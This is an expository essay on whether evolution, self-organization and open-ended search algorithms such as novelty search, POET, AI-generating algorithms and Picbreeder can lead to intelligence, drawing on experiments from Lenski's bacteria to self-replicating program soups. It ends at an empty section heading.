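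Eigen's limit led to a puzzle about the origin of life that *Hypercycle* calls Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying requires elaborate molecular machinery, and the instructions for it are too long for inaccurate copying to preserve. Part of the answer is that many errors do no harm. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* accounts for harmless mutations by replacing q with q + (1 − q)λ, where λ is the fraction of mutations that leave the molecule's shape unchanged. If λ is one half, the limit in the example doubles to about 460 sites.

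*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) applied this correction to 305 RNA molecules that catalyse reactions or bind to other molecules. It estimated that all of them could survive copying at 99% accuracy per site, which the best RNA copying molecule had already achieved in the laboratory. The estimate assumes that a molecule works whenever it folds into the right shape, which ignores sites where the exact chemical unit matters. It also covers only single genes, and even a primitive organism would need several.

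Eigen's model is very simple because it treats all mutants as equally unfit, and *Quasispecies Made Simple* points out that whether a sharp threshold exists depends on the model. Still, the calculation can be used to estimate in advance roughly how much a copying process can preserve, and the retention argument depends on that estimate. Kauffman's claim that mutation limits selection in large genomes draws on the same conflict between copying errors and selective advantage.

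### Bacteria that keep improving

The biologist Richard Lenski has run the longest test of how far selection can go in fixed conditions. His team keeps twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, descended from the same strain, in flasks with a little glucose. Every day they move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so the team can thaw them and grow them in the same flask as their descendants to see which multiply faster.

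Biologists once had reason to expect, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, that the bacteria would reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Lenski's group compared two curves for the average fitness w after t generations, both fitted to the first 50,000 generations:

Hyperbolic: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

On both curves, improvement slows down. The hyperbolic curve levels off at a fitness of about 1.7 times the ancestor's, whereas the power law has no ceiling. To decide between them, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 new competitions with bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). The hyperbolic curve predicted a gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%.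 All nine populations they could test had improved.

The power law's prediction was somewhat low, but good for one so far ahead. In earlier work, the group had also used data from only the first 20,000 generations to predict the later ones, and the power law was again accurate, while the hyperbolic curve was not. Helpful mutations make less difference to bacteria that are already fit, and different helpful mutations compete when they arise in separate lineages. A model with these two features produces a power law, which explains the curve's shape. The model also correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster.

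Fitness in this experiment means only success in direct competition under one set of conditions. *The stagnation paradox* notes that a fitter strain need not grow faster than its ancestor when the two are grown separately, and the evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when grown alone. The curve predicts how far the bacteria will outcompete their ancestors, but not what new abilities, if any, they will have.

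### Why evolution produces modules

Evolved systems also have regularities in their form, such as modularity. The parts of brains and gene networks are grouped into clusters, or modules, with many connections within each cluster and few between clusters. Modules make later change easier, because a mutation can alter one cluster without disrupting the others. But selection can't favour a trait for its usefulness to distant descendants, so biologists needed another explanation for how modules arose.

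In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson tested an old suggestion from neuroscience that modules are a side effect of limiting connections. They evolved small networks that received a pattern of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Each network had to report whether both halves contained an object. In one set of runs, selection depended only on the number of correct answers. In the other set, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time.

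After 25,000 generations, the networks penalized for connections were much more modular, scoring 0.42 on a standard index, compared with 0.18 for the others. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, the most natural division of the network put the left and right inputs in separate modules, which never happened in the runs without it. The penalty also improved performance. The typical penalized network answered every pattern correctly, while the typical unpenalized one made mistakes on about 2% of them.

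Clune and colleagues then changed the task so that the networks had to report an object on either side. Networks that had evolved with a cost typically adapted in 3 generations, while those without one needed 65. When the team reversed the order of the tasks, the figures were 12 and 222.5. They also found networks that performed perfectly but were not modular at all, which explains why selection for correct answers alone did not tend to produce modules. A follow-up paper, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), reported that the same cost leads evolving networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy.

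An engineer who wants to evolve modular networks can therefore penalize connections. The effect held on several kinds of task, including one that required information from all eight pixels at once, although the networks were less modular there. It is less certain how much of nature's modularity this effect explains. Nervous systems appear to limit their wiring, but the case for a similar pressure on gene networks is weaker. A rival explanation is that modularity evolves because environments often change in ways that recombine the same subproblems. When Clune and colleagues combined the two pressures, they got more modularity than from either one alone.

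### Why simple shapes are common

Selection can act only on variants that arise, and some arise far more often than others. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, studied polyominoes, flat shapes made of square tiles. In their simulation, a genome specified which tile edges stick together, and the tiles then assembled themselves. Any shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the highest fitness. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, and only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations, though they were no fitter than the rest.

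The explanation is that a symmetric shape repeats the same parts and so needs fewer instructions. The remaining sites in the genome can take any value, which means that far more genomes produce a simple shape than a complicated one. Johnston and colleagues compare this to a monkey at a keyboard. It is very unlikely to type the digits 01 correctly 500 times in a row. If the keyboard is connected to a computer that runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character command to print 01 500 times is enough, and that is much more likely to occur by accident. They express the bias as an upper limit on the probability that a random genome produces a form p:

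P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) estimates the length of the shortest description of the form, and a and b are constants for the system. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers the limit by a fixed factor.

Natural molecules have a similar bias. RNA chains of 30 units could fold into about 3 million structures, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 of them in a database of natural RNA, most of them simple. Structures that random sequences fold into more often also tended to be more common in nature, with a correlation of 0.71. Clusters of proteins are also much more symmetric than they would be if all possible arrangements were equally common.

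This result partly supports the case for self-organization, because the preference for symmetry comes from how the tiles or molecules assemble rather than from selection. In that respect it resembles Kauffman's "order for free". But the bias still needs heredity to have its effect, because it works through random changes to an inherited genome, and selection explains why the populations consisted of 16-tile shapes. Simple outcomes are also not necessarily useful. Johnston and colleagues accept that many of the simple outcomes in another of their models, of how yeast cells divide, might not work in a living cell.

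The finding also has limits. Simplicity sometimes has a different source, since the best solution to a problem with simple constraints is often simple, as *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) reports the same bias in "biomorphs", the branching figures that Dawkins used to illustrate evolution, but cautions that clear evidence will be harder to find in the development of real bodies. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak in traits that depend on many genes, such as height.

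### Eyes that fit the task

In *What if eye...?*, published in *Science Advances* in December 2025, Tiwary, Young and colleagues examined whether the demands on an animal predict the kind of eye it evolves. They evolved simulated animals that began with a single eye containing one light sensor. Mutations could add or remove eyes and sensors, or move the eyes around the body. Each animal learned its task from scratch by trial and error, and its score after training determined whether its design spread.

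One task was to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most animals given this task had seven eyes spread around the body, each with only four sensors. The other task was to pick out food from objects that looked almost the same. Those animals ended up with two forward-facing eyes of 225 sensors each, similar to the camera-like eyes of vertebrates. The team ran each task five times with different random starting conditions, so the difference did not depend on a single run.

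In a second experiment, they kept the food task and the two forward-facing eyes but allowed only the size of the pupil to change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which sharpened the image but let in little light, and performance stopped improving. After 30 generations, the team also allowed changes in a transparent element that could bend light. Performance fell at first because the early elements were random shapes. By generation 50 the elements were slightly convex, and they later became proper lenses with wider pupils behind them. By generation 130, the animals could reliably find the food. The lenses spread because animals with better ones made fewer mistakes, although nobody had scored the lenses themselves.

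The broad result seems more reliable than its details. In both the January 2025 preprint and the published version, the maze led to many coarse eyes and the food task to a few sharp ones. But the maze eyes in the preprint were what the team called compound-type, with a total field of view of 270 degrees, while those in the published version have a field of view of 135 degrees and resemble the unusual "eyelets" of a small group of parasitic insects. Tiwary and colleagues suggest that ordinary compound eyes, which have one sensor per unit, lost out because the simulation omits some of their advantages.

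The team chose the tasks, the scoring and the parts available for mutation. In their words, they "code the desired function through fitness". These choices limit what we can learn about nature from the experiment, because in nature no one sets the task and most animals face several at once. They also illustrate how people can steer evolution without designing its products, by specifying what an eye must achieve and leaving its shape to the search.

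### What "emergence" predicts

These examples help in assessing a complaint about the first view. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes people who explain intelligence by calling it emergent. Something is usually defined as emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simpler elements. He argues that this applies to everything larger than a quark, so it can't distinguish intelligence from anything else. He adds that people who learn that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions, although they may feel that they have learned something.

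Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to see whether any information is lost. He does not object to saying that one thing emerges from another if the speaker then gives a specific model. For instance, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum theory describes those interactions in enough detail to be tested.

The same criticism applies to "self-organization" when people use the word alone. The Gray-Scott model passes Yudkowsky's test because we can use its equations to predict which feeding and decay rates produce spots and which produce stripes. The claim that intelligence comes from self-organization fails the test until someone specifies which parts interact, by what rules, and what should happen if the claim is false. The claim that intelligence comes from evolution would fail for the same reason. Evolution has an advantage only because biologists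 have worked out what follows from particular kinds of heredity, variation and selection.

Some readers think Yudkowsky was unfair. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "emergence" conveys that a whole has properties its parts lack. That is a reasonable defence of the word as a description, but it doesn't help explain how a particular property arises. A commenter on *Is Emergence Magic?* objects that Yudkowsky addressed the loosest versions of the idea and ignored its best advocates. The commenter recalls that when a reader offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed but added that "non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism" were examples too.

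His answer is right about the word, which covers both a metal that superconducts and one that doesn't. But the reader's examples suggest a better reply, that self-organizing systems have regularities of their own, so self-organization is not unpredictable in general. Physicists can say at what temperature a given metal loses its electrical resistance, and their theory explains why the change is abrupt. Such abrupt changes in the state of a whole system are called phase transitions. The boundary at K = 2 in Kauffman's networks is a similar regularity, and so is the tendency of a system to end up in one of a few attractors. These regularities are at least as exact as anything known about evolution.

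However, these regularities do not describe function. We may know roughly how long a cycle one of Kauffman's networks will settle into, but we cannot tell from this whether the cycle helps a cell survive. *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity*, which discusses the physicist Philip Anderson's work on how complex systems arise, also distinguishes patterns that merely form from traits that are adaptive or do useful work. The Price equation differs because it includes a term for fitness. It relates a trait to the trait's effect on the number of copies, so it applies to both eyes and lumps of tissue and distinguishes between them.

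Fitness is still only a rough stand-in for function. A fast-spreading virus is very fit, and so is a parasite that has lost most of its organs. Selection favors traits that help with reproduction, so it produces the ability to see or think only where that ability helps.

### Evolution is partly a matter of accident

Evolution's regularities may also be too weak to support a claim about intelligence. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life depended on so many accidents that a second run would turn out quite differently, probably without anything like humans. Lenski's experiment is a small version of such a rerun, with twelve populations started from the same strain in the same conditions.

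Its results were partly predictable and partly a matter of chance. The fitness of the populations followed similar curves, though small differences between them persisted for tens of thousands of generations. But only one of the twelve evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in all the flasks from the beginning, and it took more than 30,000 generations to do so. This could not have been predicted from the power law. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the later samples evolved the ability again more readily than the early ones, which suggests that an earlier mutation had prepared the way.

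In 2016 another group evolved citrate-eating *E. coli* in as few as 12 generations by growing the bacteria where citrate was almost the only food left, which suggests that chance was not the only obstacle. An ability that looks like a rare accident under one kind of selection can evolve routinely under another. The same may be true of some steps towards intelligence, but a biologist would have to know which conditions select for them.

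No known law of evolution says that intelligence must increase. The Price equation applies equally well to a trait that is declining, and selection often removes abilities that use more resources than their benefits justify. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes. The simulated animals in the maze likewise never developed sharp vision, because a few coarse eyes were enough. Brains use a lot of energy, so we should expect selection to favour a bigger one only where the extra problem-solving leads to enough additional offspring to make up for the energy it uses.

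The second view therefore explains how function accumulates better than it predicts which functions will appear. Given a task and a supply of variants, researchers can often say roughly what selection will produce. In Tiwary's experiment people supplied the task, and in Lenski's flasks the task never changed. To get from simple abilities to intelligence, a population would have to keep facing new problems after solving the old ones.

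## The view that open-ended evolution is a stepping stone to intelligence

Programs that imitate evolution rarely keep facing new problems. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm, such as the one Packard used, usually solves its task or gets stuck within a few days. For example, once Tiwary's simulated animals could reliably find food, selection had little left to improve. Over billions of years, by contrast, life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organisms, including humans. Some researchers therefore hope that a program that kept producing new forms in the same way would lead to intelligent machines.

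Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros made this case in a 2017 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly. They describe evolution on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that produced all of nature, and say that no program yet comes close to it. They still think such a program is achievable, because a process can be much simpler than its products. A brain has trillions of connections, but the rules of the process behind it might be short enough to program.

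They give two reasons why evolutionary algorithms stop. One is that selection for a fixed goal discards anything that doesn't immediately bring the goal closer, such as an early precursor of wings. The other is that the possibilities run out. A robot has only so many sensible ways to walk, and a maze has only so many places to visit. In nature, however, solutions create new problems and opportunities. Trees evolved as one way of surviving and reproducing, and only then could animals such as giraffes evolve to reach their leaves.

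### What counts as open-ended

Researchers disagree about what a program would have to do to match life in this respect. One common definition requires endless novelty. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) adopts a version in which new organisms keep appearing and the system never settles into a state where nothing fundamentally new occurs. Other researchers emphasize growing complexity. Both requirements are easy to meet in uninteresting ways. A program that prints longer and longer strings of random characters almost never repeats itself, and its output keeps getting more complex if we measure a string's complexity by its compressed length.

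Practical tests have had a similar problem. In 1992 the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics", which track whether new components keep appearing in a population and persisting there. Geb, a simulated world of competing creatures, passed this test at its highest level. But Stanley, Lehman and Soros point out that such worlds visibly fell far short of nature. The creatures learned to chase one another or grow faster, and little else happened.

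Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that excludes mere noise. They imagine an observer who watches a system's products and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the product made at time T after seeing everything up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

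Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The novelty condition requires that the system always go on to produce things that are harder to predict, and the learnability condition requires that seeing more of its past products always help an observer predict later ones. A television showing random static fails on novelty, because the observer soon learns how the static is distributed and then has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, it fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

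Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student could find the designs new and learn from them, while a mouse could learn nothing from them and a far more intelligent alien might find nothing new in them. The definition also doesn't require breadth. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go, but it qualifies because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

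A dull process can still pass the test. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at random every second. The best prediction of its position at time T is its last observed position, at time t, and the expected squared error is T − t, the number of steps in between. This error grows without limit as T increases and shrinks as the observer watches for longer, so the marker is both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues could reply that the marker's position is not interesting, and that in their definition the choice of ℓ expresses what an observer finds interesting. That reply makes the definition workable, but it leaves the hardest judgment, what counts as interesting, to the observer.

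### Hintze's objection

Arend Hintze made a similar objection to earlier definitions in 2019 by building a dull system that he said met all their requirements. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, describes the model and replies to it. Each agent starts in the middle of a grid and follows a path spelled out by its genome, a string of the instructions "left", "right" and "forward". An agent earns points for every square it crosses, and earns more if few others cross the same square. The agents therefore do best by going where others don't, and the best places keep changing as the population spreads out.

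Hintze found that genome complexity, measured by compressed size, grew exponentially, as did the differences between separate runs. Yet the agents only traced longer and stranger paths. He concluded that researchers should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake and look for better definitions of complexity and diversity.

Taylor, who has studied open-ended evolution since the 1990s, disputes that the model meets all the requirements. He argues that a population must keep exploring the forms available to it and also discover "door-opening states", which make new kinds of forms available. Hintze's agents explore but can never discover such states, because each gene directly represents a move and their world contains nothing else to do. Taylor would instead have genes build structures that interact with the physics of a simulated world, so that a structure could have uses that nobody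 wrote into the genetic code.

Taylor also objects that reaching a certain level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, produced complex and varied programs early on, then nothing significantly new. This is a better objection to Hintze's advice than to his example. If door-opening states are needed to exclude the example, then growth in complexity and diversity, at least as Hintze measured them, isn't enough.

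### What open-ended evolution might require

Other researchers have tried to identify the conditions that a system must meet before it can be open-ended. Soros and Stanley proposed four in 2014:

- Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
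- The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

They built a simulated world called Chromaria to test these conditions. A creature there can reproduce only after it settles in a place whose colours match its own. It then becomes part of the scenery, so its colours give later creatures a new place to settle. Dawkins's *Hamlet* program, by contrast, fails at least two of the conditions, because its strings always have 28 characters and no string creates new opportunities for the others. The conditions are provisional, and Stanley has since relaxed the third to allow individuals to interact with all the others in their world, if the computer can handle it.

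Biologists usually say that evolution by natural selection requires variation, heredity and selection. Turney agrees that these are enough for a limited kind of evolution, but he argues from the history of life that open-ended evolution requires more. The standard account assumes a fixed arrangement of individuals within a species. It can describe cells becoming better cells, but it doesn't explain how cells became parts of an animal that reproduces as a unit.

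His own five conditions are reproduction, heritable variation, differences in fitness, fission and fusion, and cooperation. Fusion combines separate individuals into a larger one, and fission splits one apart. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living microbes that came to live inside other cells. Some of their genes have moved into the host cell's genome, so the two can no longer separate. Cooperation means that the parts give up some of their own reproductive success for the sake of the whole. In cancer, this cooperation fails and cells multiply at the expense of the body.

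Turney tested his conditions on fifteen major transitions (seven in biology, seven in human culture, and the origin of language) and found that they could account for all of them. This is a fairly weak test, because he asked whether the conditions make each transition possible, not whether they make it likely, and he already knew which transitions he had to explain. For instance, his conditions include sexual reproduction as an option, so they were almost certain to permit the evolution of sex.

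Soros and Stanley are mainly concerned with where new problems come from, while Turney is mainly concerned with how individuals combine into new kinds of individuals. To keep innovating, a program might need both. Nobody has shown that meeting either set of conditions is enough, and a program that meets them could still stall for lack of time, space or luck.

### Novelty search

In 2008, Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, an influential alternative to selection for a goal. It ignores success and selects candidates for behaving differently from those that came before. They tested it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. Usually, a robot's score depends on how close it gets to the exit. That works badly if the maze is deceptive, meaning that the route to the exit first leads away from it. Robots that go straight towards the exit end up in a dead end close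 by, where they score well. Any robot that sets out along the correct route scores worse, so selection removes it.

Novelty search scores a robot by where it ends up, compared with where others have ended up:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. After many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there scores almost nothing. Robots that reach unvisited parts of the maze score higher, and their descendants start from the skills that took them there. Eventually one reaches the exit, although the program never rewarded it for getting closer. On a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while selection for closeness to the exit found it in three.

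Novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked better, on average, than those selected for walking. But it depends on having a limited set of behaviours to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of the maze, robots could be novel by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search did hardly better than the usual method. In a closed maze, it eventually runs out of new places to go, and it doesn't create new problems to solve.

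### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, whose experiments on modularity appeared earlier, went on to propose that open-ended search could build general AI. In Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, he contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and someone eventually puts them together. He lists dozens of candidate components, from memory systems to ways of exploring, and doubts that combining them would be easy. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would instead start simply and learn how to produce general AI by itself. It would rest on three pillars:

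- Learned architectures: the algorithm searches for the layout of the neural network, which engineers usually choose.
- Learned learning algorithms: it also searches for the rules by which the network learns from experience.
- Generated environments: it keeps inventing worlds and tasks in which learning is worthwhile.

Clune gives two main reasons for optimism. The first is that systems that learn have repeatedly replaced hand-designed parts in machine learning. Early vision programs, for example, relied on handmade detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. The second is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced the human mind. Clune acknowledges that evolution used an "unfathomable" amount of computation, so an AI-GA would need to find shortcuts. He thinks the manual approach could also succeed, but on balance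 he expects an AI-GA to succeed first.

### POET

Clune considered generated environments the hardest pillar and the least studied. An early attempt at it was POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley published in 2019. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that it designs itself. It starts with one nearly flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats four steps:

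1. Make new environments. The program copies courses whose walkers are doing well and changes the copies slightly, for instance by adding a gap or raising a stump.
2. Filter them. It tries existing walkers on the new courses and rejects any course that is too easy or too hard. It prefers those that differ most from earlier ones.
3. Train the agents. Each course has its own walker, and the program improves it by testing many small random changes to its neural network and moving towards those that score better.
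4. Transfer agents between environments. From time to time, the program tests walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The transfers were essential. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along with one knee down, and this worked well enough that further training there didn't correct it. A copy moved to a course with small stumps and had to stand up to get over them. When this upright walker returned to the flat course, it beat the shuffler and replaced it. The stumps were an unplanned stepping stone to better walking on flat ground. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers could eventually handle courses that direct training could not solve.

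POET comes closer than novelty search to generating both new problems and their solutions, as evolution did with trees and giraffes. But all its problems involve walking, and it can vary only a few features of the ground. Once its walkers can cross every terrain it can represent, it can't generate new challenges for them.

### What followed

Later researchers trained agents on larger sets of tasks. Google DeepMind's AdA, an agent described in 2023, learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, while a program selected the tasks AdA could learn most from. The agent gradually learned to solve many tasks it had never seen. But Hughes and colleagues call AdA "finitely" open-ended, because the novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

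Researchers then began using large language models both to generate variations and to evaluate them. OMNI uses a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting, and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses one to write code for new environments. Hughes and colleagues think language models supply what earlier systems lacked, because training on vast amounts of human writing has taught them much of what people find interesting. Other researchers have applied open-ended search to AI software, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of versions.

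Clune's other two pillars have developed differently from what he proposed. In 2019 he could point out that an automatic search had found the best-performing network on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. But most large models since then use the transformer, an architecture that people designed. Language models also learned how to learn, in a sense, without a separate search for learning rules. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, described the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples as a kind of meta-learning. The model gained this ability through ordinary training to predict text.

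### What open-ended systems could offer

Open-ended systems could be useful well before they produce a mind, for example by supplying a learning agent with ever harder tasks. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue that an agent learns little from tasks it has mastered or from tasks far beyond it. A fixed set of tasks will therefore stop being useful, while a program that keeps finding tasks at the edge of the agent's ability could continue to teach it. They call one agent more general than another if it can do more tasks acceptably and does no worse on those the other can already do. By that standard, an agent becomes more general as it adds new skills and keeps its old ones. How general it can become depends on the tasks. POET's courses, for example, could produce only better walkers.

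Open-ended evolution may also help by producing an archive of intermediate forms. If nobody can predict which forms will lead to something useful, it makes sense to keep many, including some that look useless. Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues used this idea to help a walking robot cope with damage. They first evolved a large collection of different gaits in simulation. When the robot was damaged, it could search the collection for a gait that still worked, even if that gait would have been a poor choice for a healthy robot.

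Clune also hopes that researchers could use AI-GAs to study how minds originate. Biologists know of only one history of life, so they cannot easily separate what intelligence requires from what happened by accident on Earth. Researchers could run many artificial histories, changing one condition at a time, to see how often intelligence appears and how often general intelligence follows narrow intelligence. These experiments would be valuable even if designed training remained the better way to build intelligent machines. But they require a system that produces intelligence at least sometimes, and no one can yet use an AI-GA for this purpose.

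### Better internal representations

The remaining possible benefit of open-ended search is that it produces networks that are better organized inside. Most of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website from Stanley's laboratory where people bred images from about 2008 to 2016. Each image came from a small neural network that took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the point's colour. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The program then produced 15 new images by mutating or combining their networks, and visitors could publish the results for others to continue. Nobody set an overall goal, and people often changed direction when something unexpected appeared. In one lineage, a face led to an eye, then a frog and eventually a car.

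Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared an image of a skull bred in Picbreeder with a copy made by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's connections in the direction that reduces its error. They first converted the skull's network into a standard layered form that produces exactly the same image. They then trained a second network of the same form, starting from random connection strengths, to match the skull's colour at every point. The two images looked identical.

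The networks' internal structures were very different. Kumar and colleagues drew each unit's activity as an image to see how each network built up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units showed irregular patches that did not resemble a skull, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's representation "unified", because it represents each regularity once, and "factored", because it keeps independent features apart. They call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled".

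To see whether this mattered, they changed one connection at a time. One connection in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while changing a connection in the trained network distorted the whole image. The Picbreeder network could therefore produce related images through small changes, which should make it easier to build on. This may be because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, so later features developed on top of it. People also had little reason to keep breeding an image whose offspring were all a mess, which would have favoured lineages with well-organized networks.

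A follow-up study, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026), found that these representations help with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learning something new often loses what it learned before. The study illustrates this with the V-shaped function y = |x|. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand in which a single connection controls the slope on both sides. Using only the right-hand side, they trained it to make the slope steeper and then to restore it. Because the two sides share a connection, the left side also returned to its original shape. Networks that had learned the function from scratch tended to lose the left side over repeated cycles.

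Lehman and Stanley found a similar advantage for Picbreeder networks, which forgot much less than their trained copies. The advantage holds only when the new material fits the network's existing organization and the change isn't too large. They also reduced forgetting in fresh networks by training them to imitate the organized ones. If that works more widely, engineers might need open-ended search only to find good representations, which they could then copy using training they design.

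There are several reasons for caution about the Picbreeder evidence:

- The networks are tiny. Each draws only one image, and Kumar and colleagues analysed just the skull and two other images in depth.
- They chose which connection changes to display. They say the examples are broadly representative, and they have published the complete set.
- The cause is uncertain. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, while the copies began at full size. In an earlier experiment, networks that grew in the same way but evolved towards a target image became bloated, which suggests that the lack of a goal matters more than the growth.
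- The same few researchers did most of the work. Lehman and Stanley are also among the authors of the skull study, so their follow-up is not an independent check.

Gradient descent itself may not be the problem, either. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Kumar and colleagues had already allowed for this, and they limit their claim to conventional training towards a single fixed target.

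The evidence from large models is weaker still. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the same sum wrong when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it had separate, incompatible ways of adding. GPT-4 answers both correctly. It may have developed a single method for adding or seen enough examples to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

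Picbreeder also relied on human taste, so it doesn't show that a program could do the same by itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. Ten models at a time bred images for 20 generations per session, published the results and rated one another's work. The models produced some striking images, but Earle and colleagues judged the human collection more varied and evocative. People made bolder changes from one published image to the next.

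In the basic version of the experiment, replacing all of the models' selections with random ones hardly changed the variety scores. Either the scores don't measure what good judgment adds, or the models exercised little of it. Giving the models a thousand different personalities increased variety but also added more noisy, nondescript images to the collection.

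## Whether self-organization alone builds up function

Picbreeder copied whichever images its visitors chose. A test of self-organization alone needs a system with neither a chooser nor built-in copying, and Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) built one in *Computational Life*. They started with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In each round, or epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one longer program and split it in two again. It never scored, added or removed programs.

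The programs used an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Its ten instructions move two pointers along the string, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. Most byte values do nothing. Code and data share one string, so a running program can overwrite itself and its partner. A self-replicator in this soup is a program that copies itself over other programs it meets. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write this as a reaction, S + F → 2S, in which the replicator S uses up another program F as food, much as V uses up U in the Gray-Scott model.

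Self-replicators took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. The team detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since random strings barely compress and many copies of one string compress very well.

Few of these replicators can have been there from the start. A hand-written replicator planted in the soup took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, but without one, replicators took over that quickly in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Random mutation wasn't essential, since about half of the runs still ended in a takeover when the team switched mutation off and fixed the sequence of pairings. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

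How easily replicators arise depends on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself onto the start of the partner program, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, and the shortest replicator the team could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Planted replicators often took over in both versions, but no replicator arose on its own, even after billions of executions.

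This may be because half a replicator doesn't copy itself, so the soup has no partial success to build on and the whole replicator has to arise by chance. If it needs 25 particular bytes in particular places, a random string will have them about once in 256^25, or 10^60, tries. The odds would be better if other short replicators exist. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also suspect that length is critical, though they don't expect it to be the only factor.

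### What happens after the first copy

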